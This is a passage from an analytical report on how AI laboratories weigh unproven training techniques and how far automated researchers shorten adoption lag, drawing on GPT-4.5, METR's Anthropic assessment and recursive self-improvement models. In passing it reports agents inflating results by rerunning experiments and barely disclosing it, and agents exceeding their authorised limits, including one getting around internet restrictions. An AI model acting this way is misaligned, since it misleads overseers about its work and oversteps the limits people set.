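OpenAI accepted many unknowns at once when it trained GPT-4.5, which it intended to be ten times smarter than GPT-4. *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on a recorded 2025 conversation with members of the team, reports that they began preparing about a year before the run. They introduced changes in a careful order and checked that each one's benefit persisted as models grew. *gpt 4.5*, a commentator's selection of quotations, adds that the preparation included "a number of very large de-risking runs".

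All this testing did not remove the risk. The team said it almost always starts a run with unresolved problems, because waiting to fix them all would delay the run unreasonably. One problem in GPT-4.5's run was a crash that happened once every hundred or thousand steps, which made it easy to ignore. The engineers listed possible causes and voted on them. The real cause, which got the fewest votes, was a fault in a PyTorch summation function, on a code path that few other users reach. Correcting it also fixed several problems that had seemed unrelated.

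Established components can therefore fail too, so a laboratory that refuses every new technique still risks failure. The fair comparison is between the risk with the new technique and the risk without it.

Problems were hard to diagnose partly because warning signs are unreliable. A member of the OpenAI team guessed that when something looks very bad, it turns out fine about half the time. OpenAI had built tools to distinguish hardware faults from errors in its own code, and the team kept improving the system during the run. The estimated time to completion was something like two years early on, but it fell substantially as the team fixed problems.

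### When an unproven technique is worth adopting

The choice comes down to three quantities: the probability *p* that the technique works, the gain *G* if it does, and the cost *C* if it fails. Adopting it is worth

p × G − (1 − p) × C

on average. Take a $100 million run and a technique that saves $20 million if it works and costs $30 million if it fails. These figures are invented, as are the rest of the dollar amounts in this example. At 90% confidence the technique is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30, or $15 million. At 50% it is worth −$5 million. The break-even confidence is C / (G + C), which is 60%.

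A test has value only if its result could change the decision. With a perfect test, the laboratory would adopt the technique when it works and lose nothing when it doesn't:

| Confidence | Value of adopting now | Most that a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $15 million | $3 million |
| 60% | $0 | $12 million |
| 50% | −$5 million | $10 million |
| 12% | −$24 million | $2.4 million |

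If a technique has a 50% chance of working, the laboratory would decline it without a test and get nothing, so a perfect test is worth the full $10 million. At 12%, roughly the success rate in Narang's tests of transformer changes, only tests that use little compute are worth running. An imperfect test that passes 90% of the techniques that work and 20% of those that don't is worth $6 million at 50%. That justifies a test that uses 5% of the run's compute, but not one that uses 10%.

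This calculation covers a single run, but a laboratory that trains several models can reuse what it learns. At 50% confidence, putting the technique straight into the run loses $5 million on average, but learning whether to use it in the next run is worth $10 million. Over two runs, the break-even confidence falls from 60% to 43%. A separate test is still better if it costs less than the expected loss from a failed run, which is $15 million at 50% confidence. It is better still if another laboratory pays for the test, as DeepSeek did for Moonshot by training DeepSeek-V3.

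### Telling caution from habit

By this rule, Moonshot's decision to keep the architecture was easy to justify. The alternatives it tested had at best tied with DeepSeek-V3, so *G* was about zero, and a technique with no gain isn't worth a risk at any level of confidence. Some of what looks like institutional risk aversion is probably a sensible response to small tests that found no gain.

Meta's choice is harder to judge, because mixtures of experts offered a real saving and Meta didn't publish how confident it was in them or how much it expected to lose if they failed. Meta changed its mind within nine months, which fits the rule if new evidence had raised its confidence. DeepSeek-V3 may have provided some of that evidence, since Meta compared Maverick with it at launch. But Meta might equally have been too cautious in 2024 and realised it later.

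A laboratory's refusal to adopt a technique looks like habit when the laboratory won't pay for a test that is worth more than it costs, or when its confidence in the technique doesn't rise as other laboratories succeed with it. Incentives inside a company can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the manager who approves a change expects twice as much blame for a failure as the loss deserves, but only fair credit for a success. The manager will then approve a technique only when at least 75% confident that it will work, instead of 60%, and the company will miss every technique that falls between those two thresholds.

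The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much such problems matter. One thought better organisation could bring large gains, because executives can be information bottlenecks and parts of a company can pursue work of doubtful value, but suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that go ahead anyway. The opposing argument was that laboratories already put great effort into allocating GPUs well, especially for large experiments, which would leave little to gain.

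High thresholds can also be rational. A company that could not survive a $30 million loss should require more than 60% confidence. Automated researchers would lower that threshold only if they also made the loss smaller.

### The terms that automated researchers change

Automated researchers can raise a laboratory's confidence in a new technique by running more small tests, comparing other laboratories' reports and checking the code. This does little to settle doubts about behaviour that appears only at full size. Automated researchers also make tests cheaper, but only by reducing labour costs, so a $5 million test that consists almost entirely of GPU time would still cost about $5 million.

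The cost of failure may change more. Leaving 16,384 GPUs idle costs about $1.2 million a day at $3 per GPU-hour. Suppose the $30 million failure consists of $10 million of discarded training and $20 million of idle machines during 17 days of diagnosis. If agents find the fault in a quarter of the time, the idle machines cost $5 million and the discarded training still costs $10 million. The total falls to $15 million, and the break-even confidence falls from 60% to 43%. Laboratories that can give the idle machines other work would start with a smaller loss and save less.

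This help would matter for faults like GPT-4.5's summation bug. Instead of voting on suspects, a team with many agents could investigate them all at once, and agents could read rarely used code that no engineer had reason to open. Checking the repair would need little compute. To be 95% sure of having fixed a crash that occurs once in a thousand steps, a team needs about 3,000 steps without a crash. At about six seconds per step, the speed of Llama 3's run, that takes five hours.

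Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, drew on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers and placed debugging among the tasks that are easier to automate, because a person can check whether a fix worked and so the agent need not be fully reliable. He put monitoring of training runs in the same group, but warned that it may require high reliability. He placed working out why a system behaves as it does among the harder tasks. An agent may therefore be good at fixing a reproducible crash but poor at explaining why a model's error keeps jumping, the problem that stopped DeepSeek-V4's training.

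Owen's participants also said reliability was an obstacle to handing work to agents, and some thought researchers need to know the details of an implementation themselves. The interviews date from 2024, before agents could do much of this work, but newer tests still give reasons for doubt. In InnovationEval, agents inflated their results by rerunning the same experiment and barely mentioned it, so a laboratory has to check an agent's evidence as well as its code. The rule also doesn't cover other kinds of failure, such as the one that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026 after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

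The need for these checks works against the benefit of faster diagnosis. Suppose that a change proposed and written by agents starts with 10 percentage points less confidence than the same change from people, and needs $2 million of additional checks:

| Who proposes the change, and who diagnoses faults | Confidence | Cost of failure | Extra checks | Value of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do both | 90% | $30 million | None | $15 million |
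| People propose, agents diagnose | 90% | $15 million | None | $16.5 million |
| Agents do both | 80% | $15 million | $2 million | $11 million |
| People do both | 50% | $30 million | None | −$5 million |
| People propose, agents diagnose | 50% | $15 million | None | $2.5 million |
| Agents do both | 40% | $15 million | $2 million | −$3 million |

Faster diagnosis adds little to the value of a technique that will probably work, but it adds $7.5 million to the value of a doubtful one, enough to make it worth trying. When agents also propose the change, the laboratory's lower confidence and extra checks take away $5.5 million. That is more than faster diagnosis adds to the probable technique, and it makes the doubtful one once again not worth adopting. With $2 million of checks, the doubtful technique breaks even only if the laboratory's confidence in it is at most about 1.5 percentage points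 lower than if people had proposed it. Agents are therefore likely to reduce caution about published techniques, which come with outside evidence, before they reduce it about their own inventions.

Having more candidate changes does not by itself let a laboratory adopt more of them. If each change has a 95% chance of causing no trouble, and the risks are independent, ten changes in one run have a 60% chance of causing no trouble and forty have a 13% chance. For forty changes to have a 60% chance, each would need to be nearly 99% safe. Until agents can make changes that reliable, or quickly identify which of forty caused a fault, a laboratory will have to hold many of them back for later runs.

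## Measurements from inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Case studies and controlled tests show how each stage works, but not whether the whole process from paper to frontier model is getting shorter. Evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic released in autumn 2026 comes closer to an answer. OpenAI published figures on the work its agents do, and Anthropic let METR, which ran the speedrun study, examine its internal records. Neither company published adoption lags, so readers have to infer which stage each figure could describe.

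### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in its September report, *Research acceleration*. It also reported that researchers were each running more experiments, on a growing supply of compute, and asking for technical help less often. But people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks.

| OpenAI's measure | Stage it could describe | Why the stage may not be shorter |
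|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Reimplementation, integration engineering | It counts work done, whether or not the work reaches a model |
| More experiments per researcher | Small-scale validation | More compute would raise the count without any automation |
| Fewer requests for technical help | Integration engineering | Agents may give worse answers than colleagues did |
| People intervened in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Reimplementation, integration engineering | A task that needs a person waits until one is free |

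If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, each researcher would get 4.1 days of work done per day. Under the crowding rule used earlier, with a power of 0.4, that is about equivalent to one researcher working 1.8 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because agents do some work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as the 650 versions of the speedrun code that GPT-5.5 wrote.

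The drop in requests for help is better evidence that this stage has become shorter, because it suggests less waiting. A researcher who used to wait a day for a colleague to explain part of the training software may now get an answer from an agent in a minute. Engineers often have such questions when they fit a new technique into a large system.

The interventions can delay work for much longer than they take. Suppose that adapting a technique takes four long tasks in a row, and that half of such tasks need a person at some point. Only one chain in 16 would then finish without human help. An agent that gets stuck at two in the morning sits idle until someone is back at work, even if the fix takes five minutes.

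None of the four figures covers awareness, at-scale verification, institutional risk aversion or the wait for the next training run. Together, these take up eight of the 12 months in the invented timetable.

### A delay that came from a safety decision

In summer 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, after incidents in which its agents acted outside their authorised limits. For two weeks it paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The restrictions shifted compute to OpenAI's other models.

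OpenAI could therefore keep its chips busy, but any technique intended for the newest model had to wait. Faster researchers could have shortened that wait only by making the agents safe sooner. Meta was cautious with Llama 3 because it risked wasting its own training run, but here the possible harm extended to outsiders, and more capable agents make that harm worse. Automated researchers may therefore shorten several stages while giving their owners new reasons to stop.

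A pause can speed up the adoption of a technique that would otherwise just miss a run. In the invented timetable, researchers who work twice as fast miss the month 6 run by about a week, so the new attention layer waits until month 12. If a safety decision had delayed the month 6 run by two weeks, the layer would have been included and adopted more than five months sooner, although every technique already in the run would have arrived two weeks late.

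### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has published more figures than OpenAI, most of them about code and staff. It reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. METR's research notes cite another Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in the code each contributor merges per day. Thomas Kwa of METR inferred from this rise that AI makes Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

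The gap between eight and two is reasonable. AI systems tend to write longer code than people do, and if they use twice as many lines for the same function, eight times as many lines provide only four times the functionality. Much of the extra code may also be tests and tools that researchers would otherwise have done without. The eightfold figure covers reimplementation and integration engineering, where people write code, but not the stages where they wait for results.

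In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the company used its own models to rate who had led it. The figure covers more kinds of work than a count of merged code does, but it doesn't measure how much Claude shortened the delay in adopting new techniques. That delay may hardly change if the slowest quarter of the work still depends on people or hardware.

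Staff estimates are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. METR had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that people find such estimates hard to calibrate.

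Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the acceleration might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

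### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic supplied free model use. Its team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys, and spending on agents. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

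The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so a year of progress at the new rate equals about two years at the old one.

The ratio depends a good deal on what goes into it, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out:

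| Data and method | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| With newer unreleased models added | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first is right, the acceleration is smaller than it looks. In the example above, if the index had been rising 13.6 points a year before October 2025, a rise of 19 points a year afterwards would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4.

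METR judges from the index, the interviews and other records that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff still disagree with one another. They had not expected much acceleration, since ideas get harder to find and compute usually limits progress, so the finding deserves some extra weight.

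METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. If the pace has risen to 1.3 or 3 times its old level, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 or 2.6 times. Anthropic's staff told METR that the help came mainly from AI assisting people, and that AI contributed little entirely on its own.

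METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. It holds this view tentatively because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. This need not contradict Forethought's interviewees, who mostly blamed the running time of experiments, because a laboratory can keep progressing quickly even if its large experiments take as long as before.

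The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October. If each had its own pretraining run, a new attention layer had several chances to enter a model within a few months. In the invented timetable, where the layer is ready in month 9, it would get into a run about three months sooner if runs started monthly, without any researcher working faster. But if the three models share one pretrained base, the layer did not have those chances, and Anthropic has not published whether they do.

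### Compute, catching up and redactions

Before METR's report, sceptics had offered other explanations for Anthropic's jump. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the company might have caught up after trailing on Epoch's index, or have raised its training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times the size. Such an increase in size brings future progress forward, and the company cannot repeat it every few months.

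METR replies that it saw the compute records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth cannot explain a change of pace. Outsiders could not have settled this point. But METR's statement covers only training compute. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, they would have found better algorithms faster, and this would look much like a gain from automation.

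Progress can also accelerate for reasons mostly unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR lists other reasons its estimate may be too high, including the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check and the possibility that Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have recently risen again and the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

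A harder objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check the work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR gave Anthropic a full version of its report, about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible readings. Brinsa complains that readers received a verdict but could not see the evidence behind it.

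Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and expose commercial secrets. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

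His argument is reasonable, but the redactions hide what sped up, so a study of adoption lag can't tell which stages shortened. The company also had an interest in how the findings looked, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR's independence makes the headline figure more credible than Anthropic's own would be, but it doesn't make up for the missing details.

### Whether the gains compound

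If AI has doubled the pace of progress, better models might raise it again. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on work led by Claude and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with almost full automation plausible by the end of that year.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputes this kind of extrapolation. He argues that AI does help to build its successors, but that much of the gain is lost along the way. Doubling a model's coding speed does not double the number of good ideas it produces, and doubling the number of ideas does not make the next model twice as good. If this loop has three steps and each passes on 80% of an improvement, only 51% remains at the end. The evidence from agents is consistent with his argument, since METR expects a second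 copy of an agent on the speedrun to mostly repeat what the first one found.

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". In a METR note, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list Lambert among those who keep the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while others use it for any feedback. A laboratory could therefore be moving twice as fast as before without proving Lambert wrong, provided that each round of feedback adds less than the last.

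Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the disagreement into something measurable. They ask when acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if a laboratory added no people or chips. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another, and the loop sustains itself when

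return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, so a leak at any point lowers the whole product.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Some estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough calculation. The number of laboratory staff grows two- to threefold a year, the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold, and salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With staff weighted at one third and chips at two thirds, research effort grows about threefold a year. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls threefold a year, which is one estimate for pretraining, the return is about 1. If it falls tenfold, an estimate that also includes post-training and other improvements, the return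 is about 2.1.

The calculation leaves out automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI systems that do research, and they asked the companies to release it.

Their own calibration uses Epoch's index. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains among engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15% to a fourfold one. Below 15%, AI still speeds up research, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so a laboratory must keep adding people and chips to hold its pace.

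Whitfill and Cunningham call this calibration very loose, note that the return has been rising, and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Both work at METR, which also funded the paper, so it is not an independent check on METR's Anthropic study. The paper does explain how METR could find a doubled pace at a company whose feedback loop was still too weak to run by itself.

The paper also describes how a real acceleration can fade. Suppose that training has two parts, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that part ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold improvement. Even if that part needed no compute at all, the improvement would be only twofold. Progress speeds up while AI improves that part, then slows again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

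They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run more cheaply, and least with new architectures, which need large experiments to establish their value. The adoption cases fit this pattern. A faster kernel can go into use as soon as its output passes a test, while hyper-connections had to keep working in increasingly large runs. The acceleration METR measured could have come largely from easily checked work, and the delay in adopting a new attention layer could be almost unchanged.

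### Why a faster pace does not identify the stage

A doubled pace of progress is consistent with very different speedups at the individual stages. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's study, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, this means engineering took about 35% of the time before the speedup, and making it instantaneous would make the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast.

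The same arithmetic applied to METR's central estimate, in which AI alone raised Anthropic's pace 1.8-fold, gives these possibilities:

| If AI made researchers' work this much faster | Their work must have been this share of the process | Speed-up if their work became instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 89% | 9 times |
| 3 times | 67% | 3 times |
| 12 times, as staff reported | 48% | 1.9 times |

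Better agents could still bring large gains in the first row, but in the last row Anthropic has already achieved nearly all of them, and compute and waiting limit the pace. The public evidence does not show which row is closest to the truth, because it contains no reliable figure for how much faster researchers work. The 12-fold estimate is the weakest number in the study, but taken literally it would imply the lowest ceiling.

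A second problem is that even a complete account of researchers' speed would not show whether adoption lag had fallen. A laboratory that adopts ten techniques a year, each taking 12 months, has ten in progress at any time. It could double its pace either by adopting each technique in six months or by working on 20 at once, each still taking 12 months. Benchmark scores would rise equally fast in both cases, but adoption lag would fall only in the first.

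Scores can also rise without any adoption. Anthropic may have used better data, trained its models for longer on tasks like those in the index, or developed its own methods, which have no publication date to count from. METR's estimate covers all of these together.

The amount of compute that tests need is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which would mean experiments used nine times as much as those runs. For the same company and year, Whitfill and Wu assumed research used a third as much compute as training. Until laboratories publish the split, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay in small-scale validation and at-scale verification comes from a shortage of compute.

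A laboratory could measure the stages from records it already keeps. For each published technique used in a model, it would need the dates when someone first proposed trying it, the code first ran, the small and large tests ended, someone approved the change, and the training run that used it began. Comparing techniques adopted in 2024 with those adopted in 2026 would show which stages had become shorter. The laboratory could publish the median times without naming any technique, which would avoid most of the roadmap problem that McCandlish described.
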